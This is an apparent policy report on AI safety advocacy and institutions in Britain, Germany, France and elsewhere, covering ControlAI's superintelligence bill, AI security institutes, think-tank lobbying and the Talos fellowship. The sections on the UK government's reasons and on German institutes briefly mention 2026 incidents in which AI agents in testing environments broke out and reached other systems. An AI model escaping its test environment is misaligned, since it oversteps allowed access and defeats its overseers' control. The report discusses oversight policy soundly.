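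According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage British security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities responsible. The government would also monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could contribute to building such a system.

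The AI Act's computing threshold is easy to measure but may not match the danger. ControlAI's definition describes the danger directly, but a regulator would have to know what a system could do before it was finished. How much research the ban stopped would therefore depend on the list of precursors. A company could reasonably ask to see that list before taking a position on the bill.

Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

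Sobel's bill was unlikely to pass from the start. He introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets any backbench MP make a short case for a new law, and such bills rarely get enough parliamentary time. The second reading was scheduled for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* expected the bill to go little further without government support, but called it arguably Parliament's most significant legislative move on AI safety to date.

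ControlAI wrote the bill, so its link to the text is much clearer than any think tank's link to the AI Act. But a Ten Minute Rule bill needs only one willing MP. The bill shows that ControlAI can get its proposal discussed in Parliament, which has some value. Whether ControlAI has influenced the government at all remains unclear.

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose report calling for legislation came out six days after he introduced the bill. The two calls are unlikely to have come from one campaign. The committee has twelve members from several parties and both Houses, and its inquiry began in July 2025. Lord Alton chaired the session where Narayan gave evidence in February 2026, according to the transcript in the committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). The report also starts from present harms to people's rights rather than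 from extinction.

### What happened to the promised law

By the end of November 2026, more than two years after the first promise, the government had not introduced a law on the most powerful models.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | The new Labour government says it will "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models |
| End of 2024 | The expected draft bill does not appear |
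| June 2025 | Ministers postpone the narrow bill and plan a "comprehensive" one for the next session |
| Autumn 2025 | The government announces a consultation, which has not begun by spring 2026 |
| 7 September 2026 | Narayan's update to Parliament lists measures on AI security but no bill on the most powerful models |
| 8 September 2026 | Sobel introduces ControlAI's bill |
| 14 September 2026 | The Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for an AI bill and a regulator |
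| 12 October 2026 | Narayan says the government "will legislate wherever necessary" |
| 30 November 2026 | Burnham proposes an international agreement and sets up a Cabinet committee on AI |

The narrow bill would have required companies to submit their models to the AI Security Institute for testing, according to Mediafax. The institute would have had a legal power to test models instead of relying on voluntary access, which is roughly what many safety organisations wanted. Ministers postponed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment.

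The replacement bill was also supposed to cover copyright, which musicians and technology companies were already fighting over. A broader bill would have given more people reasons to support or oppose it. Advocates who asked for a wider law may therefore have made it easier for the British government to delay the narrow one, though the US government probably had more influence on the delay.

### The government's reasons

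Ministers have given several reasons for not legislating, and some are better than others.

The government prefers to regulate AI where people use it, through existing bodies such as the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom. This makes sense for recruitment software or medical devices, but it works less well for a model that causes harm during testing, before anyone uses it for a regulated purpose.

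**Regulation could reduce growth.** In July 2026, a minister answered a question in the Lords about AI legislation by pointing to a planned bill on regulation for growth, according to the debate transcript. In *AI Report Card Update!*, the lawyer Rupam Davé (2026) suspects a "Washington effect", in which American caution about regulation makes other governments more cautious. This explanation fits the June 2025 decision well.

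**Voluntary testing works.** Narayan told Reuters in August that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. He said ministers would consider regulation if the voluntary system no longer protected the public.

The system failed within weeks, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the American government had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The institute confirmed in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reported that Britain regained access in October after Narayan lobbied for it, and the institute started testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

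Supporters of a law can fairly say that Britain's access depended on another government's goodwill, but a law might not have helped much. Parliament could forbid a company to sell an untested model in Britain, but it couldn't make the White House release one for testing, so Britain might have gone without the model.

In his October speech, Narayan argued that governments have to create expert institutions as well as pass laws. His example was the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them.

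The example supports his critics more than it supports him. An Act of Parliament gave the inspectors of 1833 the right to enter factories. The AI Security Institute has the experts but no comparable right of entry, so it depends on invitations.

Narayan points out that companies develop and release these systems across borders, so no country can deal with them alone. ControlAI agrees, and also wants a treaty. But this is a weak reason to do nothing at home, because most international agreements need national laws to carry them out.

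### Did the AI agents change anything?

Like OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI Security Institute reported an incident with AI agents in summer 2026. It had deliberately allowed internet access, and it stopped all relevant activity while it investigated. The incident was awkward for advocates who want to give the institute more powers, though the institute published its findings.

Narayan's September update treated the incidents as serious, but not as proof that Britain needed a new law. He told Parliament that all of them had happened in testing or development environments, and that existing security measures with comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". If he is right, the next question is how to make companies use those measures. He mentioned technical guidance, a statutory code of practice and other parts of Britain's cybersecurity rules, and committed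 £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and the other on responding to incidents with AI agents.

Ministers' language changed more than their policy. In a letter to the chair of the Commons business committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By October he was saying he would legislate "wherever necessary". Burnham had by then given him a seat in the Cabinet. The prime minister said this had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI within government, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

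On 30 November Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was at a "tipping point" where AI could start to create significant harm. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that he wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the safeguards he proposed: human control over AI systems, transparency and incident reporting by developers, independent assessment, and benefits for the public. AI safety organisations have wanted something close to the first three for years. Neither report mentions a British bill to make the safeguards compulsory.

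It is hard to say how much of this attention was due to the advocates. ControlAI had been briefing politicians for about twenty months before the summer, while the government kept postponing the law. The incidents, public warnings from Anthropic staff and the dispute over access to American models then followed within about three months. These events probably explain most of the attention, but ControlAI already had contacts and a drafted bill, so it could use the opportunity in ways a new organisation could not.

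The AI Security Institute's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press. British governments of both parties have been much more willing to fund the study of AI risks than to require companies to address them.

### The bill that is open

The closest British equivalent to an EU legislative file is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in October. It would strengthen the cyber defences of essential services such as energy and health. In his speech, Narayan linked changes to the bill with the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses.

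Press accounts differ on how firm this plan is. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that there would be amendments on AI and loss of control, while LBC wrote only that the government would explore strengthening parts of the bill. In IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute noted that ministers had promised to have measures "considered", "explored" or "looked at", with no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

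Polo also identified the most important detail, which is that incident reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services, the likely victims of an attack, and not to the companies whose AI caused it. A hospital would then have to report a break-in by an AI agent, but the agent's developer would not have to report anything. Advocates could ask peers to table a short amendment extending the duty to developers, without waiting for a separate AI bill.

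Industry would accept some changes. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks praised the government's attention to incident reporting but warned against "heavy-handed regulation". Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells identity software, wanted kill switches for AI agents to be considered in the bill, an idea the government has rejected.

The 2025 dispute over copyright suggests what such an amendment might achieve. The Lords voted to make AI companies declare their use of protected works, in a data bill that was not mainly about AI. Ministers, who needed to get the bill through, refused to accept the duty but promised economic and technical assessments and a cross-party group of parliamentarians on the subject. These concessions were specific, though far less than the artists wanted.

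## Persuading governments in Germany, France and other member states

In June 2026 the German government decided to set up an AI security institute, which it could do without EU approval. KIRA, the Berlin think tank, had been asking for one since early 2025. The case is unusually well documented because the German lobby register requires organisations to name the projects they lobby on and attach the papers they send.

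### KIRA's proposal

In *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI*, published in October 2024, Privitera and Leicht (2024) praised other countries for quickly setting up AI security authorities and hiring technical talent, but saw far too little of this determination in Germany. KIRA's proposal for a German AI security institute followed on 17 March 2025, when Fox and Leicht (2025) published *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* in a specialist news service on digital policy. KIRA sent the article the same day to the Chancellery, the Foreign Office, the economy ministry and the ministry for digital affairs and transport, according to its register entry on the project, *AI Security Institute* (2025).

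The institute would have three tasks: to spot new trends in AI early, to advise the government on AI and national security, and to do technical research on threats. It would not regulate anyone or study the effects of AI on society in general. Fox and Leicht gave three main reasons:

- Germany could not count on Britain or the United States to share findings in time, and needed experts of its own to make sense of what they did share.
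- The EU's AI Office has no mandate for national security. As a regulator, it would also find it harder to win the companies' trust.
- Germany had recommended such institutes in a 2024 declaration with nine other countries and the EU. Of the signatories, only Germany and Italy were still outside the international network of institutes.

The third reason was probably the most useful in a ministry, because an official can repeat it without taking a view on how dangerous AI is.

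KIRA also wanted the institute to be a state-owned company like SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, instead of an ordinary public authority. The company would need an exemption from the *Besserstellungsverbot*, a rule that stops federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. KIRA wanted it to have access to classified material later. Fox and Leicht suggested a budget similar to the British institute's, which they put at about €60 million a year.

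The pay rule matters because an institute is of little use if it cannot hire people able to test advanced models. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI, told a Science Media Center press briefing that the German public service often puts IT experts on the same pay grade as grammar school teachers, frequently on temporary contracts.

### What the government decided

Germany's National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI safety and security institute. A small core team was already at work in early August, according to Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*. The formal announcement followed on 31 August, without a photo call, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*. For now the institute is virtual and uses the capacities of two existing authorities.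 The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers security, meaning protection against attacks and misuse. The Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, covers safety.

| What KIRA asked for | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| An institute on the international model | Created |
| Research and advice, no regulation | Agreed |
| Clear division of labour with the Federal Network Agency | Separate tasks on paper, but the agency forms half of the institute's core |
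| State-owned company | Undecided |
| Exemption from the pay rule | Undecided |
| Focus on national security alone | Starts with security and safety; the government plans to widen it |
| About €60 million a year | No concrete plans for long-term funding |

The second column draws mainly on Pralle and colleagues and on the Deutscher Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). The Bundestag text summarises a reply from late October in which the government said there were no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding.

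KIRA therefore got the institute, but so far without the features it thought would make it good. The word "safety" in the name may also mislead AI safety organisations. dpa-AFX illustrates the term with a self-driving car that notices an obstacle too late and a medical system that overlooks a tumour. These are ordinary product faults, very different from loss of human control. An AI agent that breaks out of a test and into another company's computers doesn't clearly fall within either authority's remit.

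By October the BSI had not run its own tests of Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that had caused much of the alarm, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*, a report on replies to parliamentary questions. The €250 million in that article's headline is the upper limit of a framework contract for AI platform services, not evidence of a large budget for the institute.

### Who supported the institute, and who wanted a different one

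Industry supported KIRA's position. In its June position paper *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), the German digital industry association Bitkom asked for at least €100 million for the institute's first two years and €75 million a year after that. It wanted the government to release the money in stages, and only if the institute hired top people.

Bitkom also wanted a state-owned company, an exemption from the pay rule and, in time, access to classified material. KIRA had made the same three requests in the same order in the December 2025 version of its register entry (Lobbyregister, 2025). Such a specific combination is unlikely to be a coincidence. Bitkom may have taken it from KIRA, or both may have talked to the same experts. If it came from KIRA, a think tank with fewer than three full-time lobbyists got its design into the programme of an association with more than 2,300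 member companies. That would be a success, though it would show influence on an ally and not yet on the government.

Bitkom had its own reasons to like the plan. Its members include nearly all the large international technology companies, and the institute could test their models but not give the companies orders. Bitkom also wanted the institute to stay out of AI ethics and of labour, consumer and data protection.

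Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), the CISPA security research centre and two universities had proposed something broader in October 2025. Their institute would also look at privacy, human oversight and the use of AI in workplaces, hospitals and policing, according to Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*. Kevin Baum, one of the researchers, warned against simply building another centre and adding to the fragmentation of the field, in CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*

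A narrow institute is easier to staff and can concentrate on testing. But a broad one would have more supporters when money is short, because trade unions, hospitals and consumer groups would have some use for it. KIRA's design makes the institute depend heavily on governments continuing to see AI as a security matter. That can change quickly. As Wählisch points out, the Trump administration renamed the American institute in 2025 and gave more weight to competitiveness.

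Wählisch also asks what happens when the institute finds a serious danger. Nobody has settled which authority could then demand that the company fix it, or when the public would hear about it. KIRA and Bitkom both wanted a body without regulatory powers, which makes cooperation with companies easier. It also means that another authority has to act on the findings, and an advocate could reasonably request that next.

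### Did KIRA make the difference?

KIRA easily passes the first three checks for influence. It held its position 15 months before the decision, the decision moved towards that position, and the register documents the contact. The claim that KIRA influenced the decision is weaker on the fourth check, which is ruling out other explanations.

The obvious alternative explanation for the German institute is Mythos. The model found security holes that had gone unnoticed for decades, and the German government at first had no access to it, according to dpa's *Künstliche Intelligenz*. Britain's institute was involved in the release. When Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, announced the German institute, he mentioned Mythos as the kind of model it should test quickly, and Britain's institute as an example to follow. He could have known about both without a think tank. Germany also had yet to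 keep its 2024 promise, and German AI researchers had called for an institute in an open letter before KIRA's article appeared.

KIRA's timing was also worse than it looks, because Germany was between governments in March 2025 and KIRA sent the article to ministries of the outgoing one. The interior ministry, which later led the work together with Wildberger's new digital ministry, was not among the recipients. KIRA may have met interior ministry officials afterwards, since the register lists written statements but not every conversation.

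Mythos probably explains why the government acted in June 2026. KIRA may have helped make an institute the obvious response by keeping the idea in circulation until then. The 2021 papers by British researchers may have had a similar effect before Bletchley.

The decision on the legal form should be more revealing, because many people wanted an institute but few would think of a SPRIND-style company exempt from the pay rule. If the government chooses that, KIRA's claim becomes much stronger, although Bitkom would share it. Pralle and colleagues, who work on AI law, have also drawn attention to the company model.

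The association of German AI companies registered its own demand for an institute only on 29 June, three weeks after the decision (KI Bundesverband's *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026)). It may have held that view earlier, but the entry does not prove it.

The opposition Greens want to go further. On 13 November the Bundestag first debated their motion to turn the institute into a capable, independent testing body, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026). The motion also calls for binding safety requirements for autonomous systems and for AI that develops itself or other AI. It went to committee, where the governing parties have a majority. An organisation that wants money for the institute will achieve more by persuading a few members of the governing parties than by lobbying the Greens, who already agree.

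### Computing capacity: a request with many friends

KIRA's other national project is about data centres. In September 2025 the digital ministry held a consultation on a national strategy for them, and KIRA replied with a 31-page study. KIRA's *Ausbau von KI-Rechenkapazität* (2026) lists the main proposals: putting political responsibility in fewer hands, speeding up planning and permits, and improving IT security in data centres. KIRA sent the study to members of the Bundestag, the parliamentary groups, the Chancellery and five ministries.

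An organisation worried about AI may have several reasons to ask for more computing power. KIRA's argument about the institute may apply here too, since a country without capacity of its own has to rely on others. Data centre security is also a safety matter, because someone who steals a powerful model can remove its safeguards. And an economy ministry may stop inviting a think tank that only brings warnings.

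The entry does not record what the government did with the proposals. Faster permits would be poor evidence of KIRA's influence, because every company that builds data centres wants them. Stricter security requirements would be better evidence, particularly if they used details from the study.

Entries in the register can appear months after an organisation sends a paper. KIRA sent this study on 21 September 2025, but the project's entry dates from 13 February 2026, almost five months later. Anyone who searched the register before then to see who was lobbying on data centres would have missed it. A timeline is therefore more accurate if it uses the date on which the organisation sent the paper.

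### interface, AlgorithmWatch and the German foundations

Officials in Berlin can get advice on AI from interface and the digital rights group AlgorithmWatch as well as from KIRA. AlgorithmWatch knows most about the subjects Bitkom wants the new institute to avoid, such as AI in the workplace, so it would have good reason to prefer the researchers' broader design. If the government reopened the question of the mandate, KIRA would have to persuade groups like AlgorithmWatch as well as the companies.

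Germany also has political foundations, each close to one party and financed largely by the state. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation is close to the Christian Democrats and the Friedrich Ebert Foundation to the Social Democrats, and these two parties govern together. The foundations hold events and publish papers, and their staff know the members of parliament who work on a subject. For a think tank with three lobbyists, a joint event with one of them is probably the easiest way to meet a party's specialists. Private foundations matter mostly as donors. KIRA (2026) reported no public grant above €10,000 for 2025, so it depends on private money.

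### France: an institute without a building

France announced INESIA, its national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, at the start of 2025, more than a year before Germany had its own institute. KIRA promptly used this to argue that Germany was falling behind. INESIA sits under the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security and joins up existing bodies, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory LNE. Germany's virtual institute looks more like INESIA than like the British institute that Wildberger praised.

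A network of this kind has no single director to persuade, so an outside group has to work with whichever member deals with its subject. SaferAI has experience of technical standards, so its natural partner is a testing laboratory such as LNE. CeSIA is better placed to explain the subject to politicians and the public, who influence how much money the members get for this work. It is unclear whether either group has changed what INESIA does. France's lobby register is a place to start looking, but it is less helpful than Germany's because organisations declare the subject of their lobbying and the type of official they approached but do not attach the papers.

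France also hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Its closing declaration was about inclusive and sustainable AI and put no duties on developers, yet the United States and Britain still refused to sign it. This was a poor result for organisations that want limits on the most dangerous systems. In September 2025 one of them, CeSIA, joined The Future Society and an American research centre in launching a call for governments to agree on international "red lines" by the end of 2026.

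SaferAI had more reason to be satisfied, because of a commitment made at the previous summit, in Seoul, rather than the declaration. Leading AI companies had promised there to publish their safety frameworks by the time they met in Paris, and several did so in the last days before the deadline. SaferAI rates companies' risk management, which is much easier when there are documents to compare. For advocates, a commitment with a deadline may be more useful than favourable language in a declaration.

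French officials may also be less used to taking advice from think tanks. Blum says the German, Nordic and Anglo-Saxon models involve more interaction with civil society than the French one, which also lacks Germany's network of foundations. The study is about Brussels, so it is not direct evidence of how a ministry in Paris treats a memo from CeSIA. But it fits events in 2023, when Mistral reached the president through a former minister and no French safety organisation is known to have had similar access. In Paris, hiring or befriending someone who has worked in a minister's office may achieve more than publishing another report.

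### Choosing who enforces the AI Act

Every member state has to decide which authorities enforce the AI Act at home, and outsiders can influence that decision. Germany's Bundestag passed the necessary law on 11 June 2026 (Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026)), ten months after the EU's deadline. The Federal Network Agency is the central authority, alongside existing authorities for particular sectors. *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), by the industry association Bitkom, called the law good news for companies that develop or use AI.

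The main objection concerned who would supervise AI used in policing, the courts, elections and biometric identification. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, told the Science Media Center briefing that the AI Act gives this task to the data protection authorities. The government's draft of autumn 2025 gave it instead to a new independent chamber at the Federal Network Agency, which he thought might breach EU law. He acknowledged that Germany has a separate data protection authority for each federal state and that companies would rather deal with one office, but companies are not the main concern when the police use the system.

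Hacker also wanted the authorities to have enough money. He said that a poorly funded authority can no longer advise companies on how to comply, though some politicians believe it will bother business less. His argument is a good one to take to an economy ministry.

AI safety think tanks usually treat the choice of national authority as a secondary target, because the AI Office in Brussels supervises the general-purpose models they care about most. Digital rights groups have far more at stake in that choice. In Germany, however, the choice also matters for AI safety, since the Federal Network Agency now also runs the safety half of the new institute. Arguing for more technical staff at the agency therefore supports both its regulatory role and its safety work.

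### The Netherlands, Spain and Slovakia

None of the main organisations described at the start is based in the Netherlands, Spain or central and eastern Europe. The Netherlands has smaller ones, including ALLAI and the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam. ALLAI has the better record, but it built that record in Brussels, where its president argued in 2022 that developers should be responsible for foreseeable uses of general-purpose AI. The Dutch government later joined others in resisting Germany's plan to exempt industrial AI from the Act. It is unclear whether any Dutch organisation contributed to this. Requests under Dutch freedom of information law could help to find out. Bits of Freedom has used that law to obtain companies' letters on data protection.

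Spain has a think tank on global catastrophic risks, the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, and was early to create a separate agency for AI supervision, AESIA, in 2023. The clearest example of outsiders addressing the Spanish government is a public letter from late 2023 supporting its tiered approach to foundation models. The final AI Act kept the tiers, but Spain had proposed them before the letter, so the signatories may at most have strengthened its resolve.

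In November 2026, Slovakia's government was one of six that had not chosen any authority for the AI Act, and this pending decision is the most concrete opportunity for advocates there. A local university or digital rights group could offer a short comparison of what other small states have done and what it costs. Few lobbyists are likely to compete for the attention of the official in charge.

| Country | Entry point | Typical request | Result | Strength of evidence |
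|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Chancellery, digital and interior ministries, Bundestag committees | An AI security institute with its own legal form and higher pay | Institute created; legal form, pay and budget open | Good on what KIRA asked for and when; weak on whether it mattered |
| France | Members of INESIA, ministers' offices | Limits on dangerous systems, better risk management | Institute created; no binding limits from the Paris summit | Good on what the state did; the think tanks' part is an open question |
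| Netherlands | Ministries that instruct the negotiators in Brussels | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | Duties now in EU law; effect on Dutch decisions unclear | Moderate for ALLAI's work in Brussels, weak for The Hague |
| Spain | Government, AESIA | Keep stricter duties for the most capable models | Tiers in the final AI Act | Weak, because Spain already wanted them |
| Slovakia | Ministry that has to choose the authority | Name an authority and fund it | None chosen by November 2026 | Second-hand count; no advocacy to assess |

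## Training people and placing them in public institutions

According to Talos Network, a non-profit, alumni of its training programme co-founded KIRA in Berlin and CeSIA in Paris. Others have taken jobs at the EU AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute. Training people is the slowest way to influence policy, because a graduate who applies for a fellowship today may need years to reach a post where they can influence decisions. But officials who know a subject well can keep working on it long after a campaign has ended.

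### How the Talos fellowship works

An organisation called Training for Good started the programme in 2022 as the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, and later split it off as Talos. In an advertisement on a Brussels jobs site, Talos Network set out the steps for its spring 2026 round:

1. Applicants had about a month from late September 2025 to send a CV and short essays. Those on the shortlist did a 90-minute test task and a half-hour automated interview, followed by a live interview.
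2. From late January to mid-March 2026, the fellows took an eight-week online course on the risks of advanced AI, EU technology law, industrial policy and national security. Each of them also wrote a policy brief.
3. They spent a week in Brussels in late March, with talks, role-play exercises and events where they could meet people who work on AI policy.
4. From April to October, fellows with a host organisation did a paid placement of four to six months.

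Hosts may interview candidates themselves, so some fellows finish the course without a placement. Talos strongly prefers EU citizens because many of the most important jobs in the EU institutions are open only to them.

Most hosts are think tanks, such as The Future Society, SaferAI, Pour Demain and CEPS. Talos pays for the placements, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows*, and Talos Network puts the cost at €20,000 for six months. A think tank with two full-time posts on EU policy gains a lot from a third person it doesn't have to pay. The fellow gets experience and contacts, and Talos Network (2024) reports that many placements turn into full-time posts.

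### What the 70% figure leaves out

Between 2022 and 2025, 58 of 83 Talos alumni (70%) moved into jobs that contribute directly to AI policy and safety, according to Talos Network. Their employers include the European Commission, the British institute, the OECD, national parliaments and research organisations such as RAND Europe. According to a more recent Talos job advertisement, there are 130 alumni and the share is over 70%.

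Talos counted the jobs itself and decided which ones qualified. A junior researcher at a think tank and an official at the AI Office each count as one success. The figure doesn't show how many alumni work in government or how long they stay. The post mentions an alumni network of more than 100 people, so the 83 probably exclude some recent fellows. An outsider could check at least some of the jobs on Talos's alumni page.

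A bigger problem is that the figure has no comparison group. Some of the 58 would have found such jobs without the fellowship. If the programme never puts anyone off the field, its effect is:

extra people = 58 − (share who would have entered anyway × 83)

If 40% of the 83 would have entered the field anyway, that is 33 people, and the programme can take credit for the other 25 who entered it. The cost per extra person rises as the effect shrinks. Talos expected to spend €2.5 million in 2026 and trains about 50 fellows a year, which comes to roughly €50,000 per fellow. This overstates the cost of the fellowship, because the budget also pays for a programme for senior professionals.

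| Share who would have entered anyway | Extra people in the field, out of 83 | Cost per extra person |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58 | €72,000 |
| 20% | 41 | €100,000 |
| 40% | 25 | €167,000 |
| 60% | 8 | €506,000 |
| 70% | 0 | No extra people |

Reasonable arguments exist for both a low and a high share. Training for Good's *Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship* argues that many good candidates never apply for technology policy jobs because they lack contacts, confidence or experience with applications, and that others could not afford the time without a stipend.

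That argument was stronger when the programme was small. Applications rose from 32 in 2022 to nearly 1,000 for spring 2025. In *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, Mason-Williams (2025) describes being one of 20 fellows chosen that spring while working on a PhD. A programme that accepts about 2% of applicants will mostly choose people who are good at applying, and many of them would have done well elsewhere.

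The obvious way to measure the fellowship's effect is to compare fellows with applicants who were narrowly rejected after the last interview. If half of those applicants found similar jobs, the fellowship would have raised fellows' chance of getting one by about 20 percentage points, not 70. Training for Good announced an external evaluation for early 2024, but Talos's fundraising appeals of 2024 and 2025 don't mention results. The 2025 appeal cites a survey in which AI safety organisations ranked Talos as the second-best source of policy staff in the world. This is good evidence that employers like the fellows, but it doesn't show what the fellows would have done without the fellowship.

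A reader of the 2025 appeal asked whether Talos fellows do more to reduce AI risk than the people who would otherwise have got the jobs. If the AI Office fills a vacancy with a Talos alumnus, it has no more staff than if it had hired the runner-up, so the gain is the difference between the two candidates. That difference may be tiny if both are competent, or large if no other applicant knew how to test a model.

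New organisations, by contrast, create jobs that would not otherwise exist. If the fellowship led someone to co-found KIRA, Talos deserves some credit for KIRA's work on the German AI security institute. Talos is now testing a programme to help people start organisations, and plans a separate course for them in February 2027.

### Moving between think tanks and government

Jade Leung's move from GovAI to Britain's AI Security Institute and Downing Street is the best documented. The taskforce that became the institute also brought in outside researchers. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) names Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, among them. The British government was working with his organisation, the Alignment Research Center, on the Bletchley summit.

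The evidence is thinner for the EU AI Office. Talos Network reports in its appeal that alumni have full-time jobs there and that one co-chaired a working group on the code of practice, but it gives no names or job titles. The jobs matter because an alumnus in the unit that evaluates models could make a real difference to enforcement, while one who organises meetings probably could not. Experts can also work on a text without joining the Commission, as Anderljung and Privitera did with the code.

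People also move the other way. Conrad's *Talos Network needs your support in 2025* lists Chiara Gerosa, who had advised the British science department on AI policy, and Francesca Sheeka, a former OECD analyst who had worked on the code of practice at SaferAI. Former officials can teach fellows how a ministry makes decisions, which is hard to learn from reading.

A small think tank can lose much of its lobbying capacity when one person leaves for government. KIRA, for example, would lose almost half if one full-time lobbyist left. In return, it would gain a contact who understands its arguments but has to follow a minister's or a commissioner's priorities.

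### The dispute over donor-funded placements

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, an American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical knowledge and places them for one or two years, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*.

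Three senators who led the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian was more worried that Congress might pass only one AI law before it lost interest, and that the fellows' backers would steer that law towards distant dangers.

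Lazzaro (2023), writing in Fortune, described the influence as covert. That is only partly fair, because Horizon listed its fellows on its website, but the link to Open Philanthropy was much harder to see.

In Britain, The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, investigated the government's AI taskforce that autumn. It objected to members with links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to give money and time to good causes and treats AI risk as a priority. The investigation did not distinguish these links from ordinary business interests. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023) points out that two founders of DeepMind had invested in the company of Matt Clifford, who was helping to prepare the summit. That is a potential conflict of interest regardless of Clifford's views on AI risk.

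The criticism has since spread to people who want less regulation. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* covered Horizon again, including its $2.9 million in seed money from Open Philanthropy. In November 2026, Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* quoted David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher rules. The academics Politico interviewed had feared that the same network would protect the largest AI companies from competition. The two groups of critics disagree about what the network achieves, but both think it has too much influence.

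In Europe, AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a more moderate case. It takes long-term risks seriously, but argues that effective altruism and longtermism have gaps when applied to AI's social and political effects, and that they receive "outsized resources".

Talos, including its original programme, has about $2.6 million in funding from one source. Open Philanthropy's *Training for Good Operating Costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship* lists $461,069 for the original programme. Open Philanthropy then recommended $662,378 for Talos, according to its *Talos Network General Support*, and Good Ventures lists a further $1,493,840.

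Talos also looks for people who share its concerns. In its post on an effective altruism forum, it describes its fellows as "mission-aligned people who take frontier AI risk seriously." In the advertisement on the Brussels jobs site, it asks only for a deep interest in AI and its effects on society. Some of the organisations that host fellows, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, are closer to the digital rights tradition than to AI safety.

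The American criticism applies only partly to Talos so far. Horizon fellows are paid with a donor's money while they work in a senator's office. Talos fellows mostly spend their donor-funded months at a think tank, and if a public body later hires them, it pays their salary.

Talos has asked new donors for €200,000 to place fellows directly in European government institutions, because some of these cannot accept staff funded solely by one American donor. The money would pay for ten junior placements. It would make up only 8% of Talos's 2026 budget, so the existing donors would still pay for most of the selection and training. The new funding might therefore meet an institution's rules but do little to satisfy AlgorithmWatch.

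### Two replies to the critics

Supporters reply that governments need the help. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, told Politico that public offices should have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them. He also said he hoped fellowships would one day be unnecessary. Chiara argues in *Europe's current role in the global governance of AI* that Europe can't evaluate or regulate AI systems independently unless it trains more people. The argument is strong as long as the AI Office has so few people to evaluate models. It justifies training more experts, but not necessarily letting one funder pay for most of them.

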